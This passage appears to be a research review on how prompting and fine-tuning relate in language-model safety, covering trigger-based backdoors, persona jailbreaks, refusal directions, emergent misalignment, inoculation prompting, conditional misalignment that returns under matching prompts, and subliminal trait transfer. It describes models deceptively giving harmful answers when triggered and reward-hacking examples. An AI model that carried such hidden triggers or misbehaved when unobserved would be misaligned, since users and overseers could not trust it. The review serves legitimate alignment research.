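To create a backdoor, Su and colleagues trained models on 500 malicious answers to prompts that contained a trigger and 500 ordinary answers to prompts without it. Without the trigger, the models refused at least 95% of harmful requests. When the trigger was present and the prompt also suited the evil character, Llama-3.1-8B gave usable harmful answers 89% of the time and Qwen2.5-14B 95% of the time. In the Qwen model, activations moved strongly along the evil vector during these successful attacks. They also moved strongly along it when a prompt that suited the character jailbroke a model fine-tuned to be evil all the time.

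This evidence is correlational, as Su and colleagues concede, and their choice of comparison makes a correlation likely. They averaged activations over the reply and compared successful jailbreaks with harmful requests that had failed. A reply in a villain's voice may activate the evil vector whatever caused the model to write it, while a refusal would not. Comparing these jailbreaks with successful ones that use no persona would show whether the vector is specific to character. The prompts also had almost no effect on ordinary models, so the experiment mostly concerns jailbreaks that bring out a character already added by fine-tuning.

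Lu and colleagues come closer to a causal test for prompts. They limited how far activations could move from the assistant persona, which made persona-based jailbreaks less successful. To test the hidden-variable claim, researchers would have to apply the same limit to a model that fine-tuning had already moved away from that persona.

### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

Researchers who look for a shared safety feature assume that safety can be separated from the rest of what a model has learned. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, found no such separation in five Llama and Qwen models with up to about 7 billion weights. A subspace consists of all the combinations of a set of directions. A plane, for example, consists of all the combinations of two directions within it.

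Ponkshe and colleagues found the directions that accounted for most of the weight changes made by safety training, then fine-tuned the models on either harmful answers or mathematics problems. The harmful and mathematics updates lay along these directions to the same extent. If the directions were specific to safety, the harmful updates should have lain along them more. For both kinds of update, keeping only the part along these directions preserved more of the update's effect than keeping an equally large part along random directions. The researchers concluded that these directions have a large influence on behaviour in general.

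They next trained models on data that was one-fifth harmful and four-fifths mathematics, and tried to remove the harm from the resulting update. Removing the part of the update along the main safety directions made the models less harmful, but it also reduced their gains in mathematics, with no special advantage for safety.

The team also measured how much the updates' subspaces overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, two planes in three-dimensional space that meet at a right angle share one of their two directions, so their overlap is 0.5. Two random planes in that space have an average overlap of 0.67, so a score means little without a baseline. Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. But in models with general alignment training, the harmful and mathematics updates overlapped most, even though harmful fine-tuning and alignment training should both affect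 safety.

Ponkshe and colleagues found much the same in activations, where two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with harmless prompts. The apparent conflict with the work on refusal directions may arise because the studies measured different things. Ponkshe and colleagues looked at the directions in which activations vary most, but a signal can control a decision while adding little to that variation. Suppose the topic of a request changes activations by up to 100 units in one direction, while the decision to refuse changes them by one unit in another. The main subspace will then reflect the topic, although removing the smaller component would prevent refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues also recorded activations at the last token of the reply, whereas Arditi and colleagues recorded them before the reply began.

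The finding counts more strongly against the idea that harmful fine-tuning makes a targeted change to a safety mechanism. If harmful and useful training move the weights in overlapping directions, fine-tuning may weaken refusals as a side effect of a broad change. This would help explain why training on ordinary instructions also weakens them. A prompt and fine-tuning could then have the same effect on the refusal signal even if only one of them was meant to change it.

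### Many causes, one bottleneck

Like the drift in activations under many harmful examples, evidence of a shared direction is easy to overinterpret, because any successful attack has to change whatever decides between refusing and answering. Suppose that decision depends on two numbers in the activations, h = (h₁, h₂), as follows:

log-odds of refusing = h₁

The model starts at h = (4, 0), where it refuses 98% of the time. A jailbreak prompt shifts the activations by (−8, 6), and fine-tuning shifts them by (−8, −6). Either shift lowers the log-odds of refusal to −4, so the model refuses 2% of the time. A researcher who measured only h₁ would see identical effects from the prompt and the fine-tuning. But the cosine between the two shifts is 0.28, and the difference in h₂ might affect how the model answers other questions.

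Refusals seem to depend on a narrow range of blocks. Orgad and colleagues could disable them almost as well by changing weights in five to seven consecutive blocks, at most 16% of the model, as by changing weights throughout the model. They found no similarly narrow range for harmful answers.

Several different signals can also feed into this bottleneck. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability or information. Steering models along any of these directions produced the same trade-off between refusing more of what the model should refuse and refusing too much. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, reached a related conclusion mathematically. They considered small changes to a harmful request that preserve its meaning but move the model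 towards answering. The effect of these changes can be divided exactly into contributions from attention, MLPs and other parts of the network, so even two prompts could weaken refusals through different parts.

Stopping two failures by intervening at a bottleneck also doesn't prove that they arose in the same way. Suppose a customer's request for a play or fine-tuning could suppress the refusal signal in the restaurant's assistant. Restoring the signal might stop the assistant from giving away the sauce recipe in either case, but that wouldn't show that the request and the fine-tuning had suppressed it in the same way. Similarly, Orgad and colleagues describe the weights they removed as necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient to produce them, so removing those weights should prevent harmful answers from any cause that depends on them.

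To find a shared cause, researchers have to intervene before the decision to refuse and measure behaviour that doesn't involve refusing. To test a persona, they could hold its activations at their normal level in a prompted model and a fine-tuned one, then ask both for advice on a harmless subject. If the persona caused the bad behaviour in both models, they should give good advice again. Repairing only the refusal signal would not change their advice.

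## How emergent misalignment compares with misbehaviour induced by prompts

Emergent misalignment appears in answers to harmless questions, where refusals play little part, so researchers can use it to test the idea of a shared persona in a way they can't with most jailbreaks. If prompts and fine-tuning shift the same persona, bad examples should cause similar misbehaviour whether a model reads them in its prompt or trains on them.

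### Insecure code and its controls

In Betley and colleagues' main dataset, the assistant answers simple requests with insecure Python code. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, team member Evans (2025) describes the user as a novice who might use the code, which makes the assistant's behaviour malicious.

The team tested the fine-tuned models on eight questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would wish for. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 for alignment. GPT-4o's 20% rate comes from these eight questions. Its rate on a larger set was 5.9%, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). GPT-3.5 Turbo had lower rates than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless the researchers asked it for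 code. Evans reports a stronger effect in GPT-4.1.

Three control models showed almost no misalignment on the eight questions. One had trained on secure code, so training on code isn't enough to cause the effect. Another had trained on insecure code that the user had asked for and given a reason for wanting, such as teaching. The third had trained on harmful requests and compliant answers. The second control is the most informative because the assistant's answers are the same as in the main dataset, so the difference must come from the user's request. (Dubiński and colleagues later found that such models do become misaligned when a prompt resembles their training data.)

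Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, looked for this difference in a Qwen model's gradients. After subtracting the average gradient, Giordani found that the gradients from the two sets of insecure code often pointed in opposite directions, and took this as a sign that the model responds to the intent behind the code. But subtracting the average removes whatever the two sets have in common. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

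*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) measured how strongly the first training step on each dataset favours misaligned answers. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, insecure code favoured them only about 7% more than the same code with an educational request, and ordinary chat data favoured them more than either. After 375 steps, the models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers at least as often as the others (4.5% to 8.0%, compared with 1.8% to 5.2%). The user's intent therefore has a small effect on training in this model, but the model's answers didn't show the contrast that Betley and colleagues found between the two datasets.

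### Misaligned models that still refuse

Fine-tuning can produce at least two kinds of failure. A restaurant assistant with emergent misalignment might still withhold the sauce recipe but tell a customer that undercooked chicken is safe, while one that has only learned to comply would give away the recipe and answer the chicken question correctly. Betley and colleagues' models differed in roughly this way. A theory that treats a prompt as temporary fine-tuning therefore has to predict which kind of failure a given prompt will cause.

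Emergent misalignment doesn't require breaking a refusal safeguard, so the weak-point claim can't explain it if the weak point is the refusal mechanism. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. Before fine-tuning, this version gave bad answers in a few narrow areas but was not broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary GPT-4o. Safety training made more difference when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers in o3-mini, where the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned.

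Giordani proposes a broader kind of weakening, in which fine-tuning erodes all of a model's earlier alignment and lets the base model's behaviour return. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested this in Qwen2.5-32B in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They found the direction in which activations had changed between the base model and the assistant, then checked whether further fine-tuning reversed that change. Fine-tuning on secure code and on insecure code reversed it by similar amounts, with a cosine of about −0.75 to −0.80. Only LoRA training on insecure code produced clear misalignment, so such erosion isn't enough to cause it.

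*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across 8 models and 13 training datasets. Models with emergent misalignment could have similar overall rates of misaligned behaviour but differ greatly in which kinds they showed. A prompted model and a fine-tuned model could therefore misbehave equally often but in different ways.

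### Bad advice in a prompt

Researchers first observed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning and steering. Afonin and colleagues showed that examples in a prompt can also cause it, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. Liu and colleagues then studied when this happens, using risky financial advice and reckless sports advice from datasets that cause emergent misalignment when models are fine-tuned on them.

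Gemini 3.1 Pro received eight pieces of bad advice as examples of how to respond, then answered 35 questions unrelated to money, physical danger, medicine or crime. Its answers were misaligned 28.6% of the time after bad financial advice and 31.4% after bad sports advice. When the same advice appeared as documents to consult, the rates were 1.1% and 1.4%.

The documents had a large effect once the prompt also told the model to continue their style and attitude. In one test with financial advice, this instruction raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 68.0%. With safe documents of the same length, the same instruction produced none.

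The persona account explains the basic contrast between documents and demonstrations better than the gradient-descent account, since a person can read reckless advice without being reckless. The gradient-descent account could also explain it, because fine-tuning usually trains a model only on the assistant's answers, so advice in a document shouldn't count as a training example. But the instruction to imitate the documents adds no examples, and it made them more effective than the original demonstrations. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, ordinary instruction following would also explain why a model told to imitate harmful text gives harmful answers.

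The number of examples also has a different effect in prompts than in training. The bad financial advice affected Gemini most with two to eight examples and less in longer prompts, as Gemini refused more often. Evans reports that misaligned answers became gradually more common during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues also found that misalignment usually increased as the loss on the training data fell. If each example in a prompt acted as a training step, adding more bad advice should have made Gemini more misaligned.

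Many models don't respond to the examples. Liu and colleagues found no effect in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. They also tested open Qwen and Mistral models with up to 128 examples, and most either refused or became incoherent. Yet Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, produced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5 models by fine-tuning them on the same two kinds of advice. This close to matched comparison suggests that a model can resist bad examples in a prompt and still be vulnerable to training on them. However, the fine-tuning sets contained thousands of examples, so the amount of data could explain part of the difference.

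### One direction or several

Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 that all misaligned models might have moved along the same direction in their activations. They calculated each direction from misaligned and aligned answers, as for a persona vector, and compared the directions across models trained on different datasets. The cosine similarities were mostly above 0.8.

Wang and colleagues found similar evidence in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data. One of these, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

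Li and colleagues dispute that the direction is general. Soligo and colleagues had found their high similarities among models trained on medical, financial and sports advice, and in all three datasets users ask for recommendations. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, Li and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. This difference is partly due to format. When they rewrote the medical advice as code with the same content, its direction in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had a cosine of only 0.46 with the original. Changing a dataset's format in this way also cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) similarly found that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length.

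Two directions can share a component even if their cosine similarity is low. Suppose the direction from the advice model is (1, 2, 0) and the one from the code model is (1, 0, 2), where the first number represents a persona that both models have in full and the others reflect their training data. The cosine similarity is only 0.2.

Li and colleagues' most striking result doesn't fit a simple shared-persona account. An Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction from its activations lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model instead raised it to 15.28%. If the two directions shared a persona, removing either one should have lowered the rate.

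This was a single case, and Li and colleagues don't report the effect of removing a random direction. Such a control can change the conclusion. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that directions taken from one family of models reduced unwanted code in another family's answers, but random directions worked about as well. In a related experiment, Drake and Eberstadt found that steering a Qwen model away from the misaligned persona while it trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from about 24% to about 50%. Random directions caused no increase, so removing or opposing a direction can backfire for reasons specific to that direction.

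Li and colleagues used full fine-tuning throughout, which may also have affected their comparison. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code with LoRA, its activations moved towards the misaligned persona (cosine 0.11) and its misalignment rate was 3.41%. With full fine-tuning on the same data, the activations moved slightly away from the persona (cosine −0.10) and the rate was 0.34%. An insecure-code model's direction might therefore differ from an advice model's partly because full fine-tuning works differently on the two datasets. This can't explain everything, since Li and colleagues' code-trained models still gave many evil answers.

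LoRA and full fine-tuning moved the same model in opposite directions along the persona axis, even though they used the same examples. This is also a problem for the update-rule claim. If a prompt containing those examples is equivalent to training, its effect can't match the effects of both methods.

Nadaf provides the best evidence that fine-tuning uses something prompts can also control. Nadaf first ran the same text through an instruction-trained Qwen model, with no further fine-tuning, after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. The difference in the model's activations gave a small set of persona directions. Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas, including code, and the directions from different areas overlapped far more than chance would predict.

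Nadaf then removed these persona directions from the model's activations throughout narrow fine-tuning. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 0.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Removing an equal number of random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

The hidden-variable claim predicts both results, since directions that Nadaf found using prompts also control a failure that training causes. But removing these directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data, so the intervention may not have specifically blocked that behaviour's spread to other subjects. The experiment also tested only one model.

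### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, which weakens as a question becomes less like the training data. They tested this with 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. For each prompt, they recorded the activations at its last token before fine-tuning, and compared them with the average activations for the training prompts:

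distance = 1 − cosine(prompt, training average)

GPT-5.4 scored each of the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for evil. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and this score was −0.73, where −1 would mean that the score always fell as distance rose. Before fine-tuning, the average correlation was −0.07, so the pattern came from fine-tuning.

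The figure makes distance look like a better predictor than it is for individual prompts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between similar prompts. If distance explained 10% of the variation in individual scores, a correlation of about −0.32, averaging in groups of 20 would reduce the other 90% to 4.5% of the original variation, and the correlation would become about −0.83.

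Zhang and colleagues used activations to predict alignment scores for individual questions, which avoids this problem. Their predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation in those scores. They used LoRA, so the scores can be predicted without full fine-tuning.

Distance also fails to predict some changes. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of a question, which left its meaning largely intact but could greatly change how evil the answers were. Distance had almost no correlation with these changes.

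### A comparison with different examples

To compare fine-tuning with prompting, Li and colleagues made each of four models misbehave in three separate ways: by fine-tuning it on insecure code, by telling it to be evil in a system prompt, and by giving it eight demonstrations of evil answers. They then gave the models about 2,000 user questions and again calculated the correlation between distance and evil scores.

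| Model | Fine-tuning on insecure code | Evil system prompt | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | +0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | −0.645 | −0.663 | +0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | −0.836 | +0.693 | +0.720 |
| Average | −0.745 | −0.082 | +0.429 |

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a persona that a prompt brings out. But the fine-tuned models learned from insecure code, while the prompted models were shown evil answers to Betley and colleagues' eight chat questions. Every column gives the distance from the insecure-code data, so only the fine-tuned models' distances are measured from examples they had seen.

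Measuring distance from the coding tasks for both models could produce opposite correlations even if prompting and fine-tuning generalised in exactly the same way. For example, the coding tasks might lie at 0 on a line, the eight chat questions at 10, and three test questions at 2, 5 and 8. If misbehaviour always fades with distance from the examples each model was given, the model fine-tuned on code will behave worst at 2, and the model with chat demonstrations will behave worst at 8. The correlation between misbehaviour and distance from the code will then be −1 for the fine-tuned model and +1 for the prompted one.

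For a matched test, researchers would put insecure code in one model's prompt and fine-tune a copy of the model on the same code, then do the same with the evil chat answers. They would measure distance from the examples each model had received. They would also have to use the same number of examples for prompting and fine-tuning, since Li and colleagues compared eight demonstrations with 6,000 coding tasks. If the two methods then gave similar correlations, the contrast in the table would have come from the data. If the code in the prompt led only to more insecure code, the methods would differ in whether the code causes broader misalignment at all, regardless of distance.

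The comparison with the evil system prompt is more informative. The prompt contains no examples, so there is no better starting point for measuring distance. And if fine-tuning on insecure code put a model in the same state as telling it to be evil, its evil scores should vary across questions in the same way, whatever the distance represents. In Gemma, the correlations were −0.836 and +0.693, so the two states can't be the same. The Qwen models also showed a clear difference, but Olmo's correlations were almost identical. The average of −0.082 doesn't show this disagreement between models.

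The two kinds of prompt differ from each other, so the table doesn't show a general difference between prompts and weight changes. In Olmo, the evil system prompt gave −0.663, close to the figure for fine-tuning, while the demonstrations gave +0.773.

The results count against the simplest hidden-variable claim, in which every kind of bad training or prompting raises the probability of one evil persona by the same amount for all questions. They could still fit a persona estimate that depends on the question. Training on insecure code would then raise the probability of a malicious assistant most when a question looks like a coding task. Evans reports that models trained on insecure code did give more misaligned answers when asked questions in the format of a coding task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found the same dependence without code. When asked to tutor,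 even in a new subject, models trained as bad tutors misbehaved far more than models trained to give bad critiques.

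## How prompts present during training change what is learned

Most of the comparisons so far prompt one copy of a model and fine-tune another. Researchers can also combine the two by including a prompt in the training data. If prompts and weight changes act on the same quantity, the model should learn less of a behaviour during fine-tuning when the prompt already brings it out.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

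In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this idea as a way to control what fine-tuning teaches. They edited the training prompts to include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, left the answers unchanged, and removed the instruction after training.

In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on maths problems, half of them answered in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. In a second training run, the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" was added before the Spanish examples only. This time the model answered in French and never in Spanish, although half of its training answers were still in Spanish. Inoculating the French half this way instead had the opposite effect.

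The method also works against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, on examples of reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating), and on unpopular tastes in art, which also caused misalignment. Telling the models during training that they were malicious, evil assistants greatly reduced misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

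The content of the instruction matters. An instruction saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors protected the model, while a similar one that did not mention errors did not. In another test, researchers first taught a Qwen model that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, though the same method worked less well with Alice, an assistant who wrote in capitals.

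*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It also cites evidence that inoculation only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

### Less left to learn

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so training changes the weights less. In the one-number model of gradient descent used earlier, let the log-odds of a bad answer be a + b, where a is the default log-odds and b is what the instruction adds when present. Each training step is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the bad answer, so the step is small if the instruction has already made that answer probable.

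Suppose a starts at −2.2, which makes a bad answer 10% probable, and training continues until the probability is 99%, or log-odds of 4.6. If the instruction is absent during training, a has to rise by 6.8. If it is present and b starts at 4.4, the bad answer is already 90% probable and the log-odds need to rise by only 2.4. Gradient descent splits this rise equally between a and b, because both affect the prediction equally, so each rises by 1.2. When the instruction is then removed, a bad answer is 27% probable, compared with 99% after ordinary training. Because b has risen, the instruction also has a stronger effect than it had before training.

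Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, proposed a similar formula for any measurable trait:

change in default level = k × (level in training data − level the instruction already produces)

Here k is the fraction of the learned change that carries over to prompts without the instruction, which is one half in the example above. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, the training data has a level of 90, and the untrained model has a level of 70 with the instruction and 10 without it. If k is 1, inoculated training raises the level without the instruction from 10 to 30, while ordinary training raises it to 90. Wichers and colleagues measured k in 32 comparisons with GPT-4.1 mini and found values mostly close to 1.

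The formula predicts that instructions which bring out more of the unwanted behaviour before training will better prevent the model from learning it. In four settings, the correlation between how much an instruction brought out the behaviour and how well it protected against it ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The formula also predicts that, as a side effect, an instruction can block behaviour that researchers want. Asking for playful answers during training stopped GPT-4.1 mini from learning playfulness, but also stopped it from learning the empathy the researchers wanted, because playful answers also tend to be empathetic.

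The Bayesian account explains inoculation equally well. Wet grass is much weaker evidence of rain if somebody left a sprinkler on, and a bad answer is weaker evidence of a malicious assistant if the prompt asked for it. Suppose a malicious assistant gives bad answers 90% of the time whatever the prompt, while an ordinary one gives them 80% of the time when instructed to and 1% of the time otherwise. A bad answer in training then adds 4.5 to the log-odds of the malicious persona without the instruction and 0.12 with it.

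Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, call this "explaining away" and extend it to other methods. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on data in which 5% of the examples showed an unwanted trait, such as overconfidence. Prompting for the trait or steering the activations towards it during preference training reduced how much of it the model learned. Conversely, Drake and Eberstadt found that steering a model away from the misaligned persona during training made it more misaligned afterwards. These experiments support the idea that prompts, activations and weights all contribute to one quantity, but they don't show that a prompt contributes by performing gradient descent.

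Some evidence doesn't fit either version of the explanation. Wichers and colleagues trained models on code that cheats by passing only the tests it is given. A single example of cheating in the training prompt was among the best inoculations for a Qwen base model, although none of the prompts they tried had made that model cheat before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) likewise found that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out the unwanted trait before training, perhaps because the models refused.

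A prompt can make an answer more probable without making it common enough to appear in a test. Raising its probability p from one in a million to one in a thousand halves its log-odds distance from an even chance. But 1 − p hardly changes, so the first gradient steps would be almost as large as before. The prompt may also protect because the model ties the behaviour to whatever text accompanies it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites work in which Riché and Warncke attribute part of the protection to having any fixed prompt during training. This can't be the whole explanation, because unrelated instructions protected much less in Wichers and colleagues' tests.

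### Misalignment that returns with the right prompt

In the worked example, training strengthens the instruction's effect but raises the default only a little. Dubiński and colleagues found that real models can behave this way, and that the same problem occurs with methods other than inoculation. They trained models with several changes that seem to prevent emergent misalignment, then tested them with ordinary questions and with prompts that resembled the training data. Some failures appeared only with the prompts that resembled the training data, and they call these failures conditional misalignment.

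| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, prompt resembling training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% benign chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 on the same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 benign chats | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

For the first three rows, the prompt only asked the model to write its answer inside a Python template. Training on benign data after the insecure code lowered the rate much more than mixing the two, but not to zero.

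The inoculation experiment used the facts about Hitler's life that Berczi and colleagues later put in prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning on these facts made GPT-4.1 identify as Hitler 31% of the time on questions in the training format. Ten models were then trained on the facts with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without the instruction, seven of the ten identified as Hitler at most 1% of the time. With it, the rate was close to 100%, far above the 31% that inoculation was meant to reduce.

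Other instructions brought the persona back, including one to be funny when role-playing and one never to adopt unexpected characters. The second result is hard to explain if the model treats the prompt as evidence about its character, because an instruction against unexpected characters should make Hitler less likely. The model seems to have linked the persona to the instruction's wording or form as well as its meaning. Chance also plays a large part. With the instruction to be funny, some models never identified as Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time.

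A prompt is more likely to trigger misaligned answers if it produces activations similar to those from training. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five sets of bad advice with the malicious-assistant instruction. The models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the instruction. For a range of system prompts, the researchers compared the activations just before the reply with the average activations for the training examples. The rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity of the prompts' text.

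The difference was larger in a test with capital letters, where the behaviour's correlation was slightly negative with similarity of text and 0.90 with similarity of activations. These results are correlational. Some prompts in the misalignment test asked directly for bad advice, which could produce both similar activations and bad answers without one causing the other.

If surprising data causes the weights to change, training a model on answers it would have given anyway should cause little conditional misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on those answers with the same prompt. They discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a", so that the model would have something to learn. When tested with the training prompt, the model gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time, compared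 with about 22% after training on another model's wrong answers. Unlike the other model's answers, its own caused no misalignment under prompts that merely resembled the training prompt. The prediction held for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but not for Qwen3-32B.

Researchers can weaken the link by showing the model when the behaviour does not apply. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) left the inoculation prompt off some clean examples, and the unwanted behaviour then appeared less often under other prompts. Inoculating earlier in training doesn't solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marked the risky data with a special token, and prompts containing similar cues still raised misalignment, often even when they negated the marked instruction.

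### Good data in the wrong context

Good training data can also cause misalignment, though the failure is narrower than the conditional misalignment that bad data causes. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* reports experiments in which four Llama and Qwen models were trained on 1,000 acceptable answers, for instance about choosing farm animals by sex. When asked about people, for whom the same choice would be discrimination, the models gave misaligned answers 29.2% to 51.1% of the time, up from 0.6% to 3.4% before training. Training on advice to share research data had a similar effect on questions about app users' private data. Answers to most unrelated questions hardly changed.

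The researchers traced this context confusion to similarity between the training and test questions, which produced similar activations even before fine-tuning. As in the regression example, a gradient step changes a linear layer's weights by adding errors multiplied by inputs, so it changes the output for a new question most when its activations resemble those for the training questions. Rewording the test questions reduced the effect but didn't remove it, so shared vocabulary isn't the main cause.

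To test the explanation, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the test questions from the model's activations during training. This substantially reduced misalignment in most settings, but it also made the training less effective. The average loss on the training answers was 1.32, compared with 0.94 after normal fine-tuning, so some of the reduction in misalignment may have come from weaker learning in general.

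The directions associated with misalignment in the three subject areas were almost perpendicular, so a single evil persona can't explain the results. A hidden variable could still be involved, but it would have to represent the kind of situation the model is in.

Putting between 2 and 32 good answers from the affected subject in the prompt almost eliminated the problem in most models, without changing their weights. In the privacy test, adding 50 such answers to the training data brought misalignment back to its original level, whereas up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably help. The same kind of example therefore helped both in the prompt and in training. This doesn't show that the two share a mechanism, since a model could copy the pattern of the good answers in its prompt while the error in its weights remains.

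### Traits hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which fine-tuning passes a trait from one model to another through data that doesn't mention it. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers, then take a copy of the same model without the instruction, the "student", and fine-tune it on the rest. After fine-tuning, the student can become more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

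Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, cite a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that helps explain this. A small enough gradient step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. A simplified case shows why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small vector d, and let g be the gradient of the student's output for some input. The two outputs then differ by about g·d. If the loss is half the squared difference, a gradient step changes the student's weights by:

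η (g·d) g

The component of this step towards the teacher is proportional to (g·d)², so it is never negative, whatever the input. Training on data about numbers can therefore move the weights towards those of a teacher with a preference for cats.

A teacher that differs from the student only in its prompt has the same weights, so d is zero and the theorem doesn't apply directly. Applying it would require replacing the prompt with an implicit weight update, which is different for every query. The theorem also gives only the direction of a small step, so it doesn't guarantee that the student's favourite animal will change.

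Inoculation in this case means training the student with the teacher's instruction in its prompt. The student then already predicts numbers with the same probabilities as the teacher, so the gradient is zero on average. Tan and colleagues found early evidence that inoculation reduces the transfer.

Subliminal learning also allows a strict comparison between prompting and fine-tuning, because the same number sequences can go into the prompt of a student that has not been fine-tuned. If the numbers changed the student's preferences only through training, that would be evidence against the update-rule claim, because identical data would have different effects in prompting and fine-tuning. But this evidence would be limited, because different methods of fine-tuning on the same numbers also give different results.

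*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) varied the LoRA rank used to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After LoRA training, the figure was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. With full fine-tuning, the preference did not transfer. If the numbers also had no effect when placed in a prompt, prompting would match full fine-tuning but not LoRA.

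The effect also depends on the text around the numbers. The rank-32 student reached 50.4% with Qwen's default system prompt, which was used during training, but only 12.9% with no system prompt. When Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, most of the effect returned for cats and eagles, while switching it on everywhere except that word produced very little. A fair test of the numbers in a prompt would therefore need to use the same system prompt as the training and account for the amount of data, since each student trained on 10,000 examples.

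*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) gives some support to the hidden-variable claim through a different comparison. It measured how fine-tuning a student on a teacher's output changed the student's preferences among 30 related traits, such as colours. The student's preference for a related trait often increased more than its preference for the teacher's own trait. For example, training on numbers from a teacher told to prefer emerald could raise the student's log-probability for green more than for emerald.

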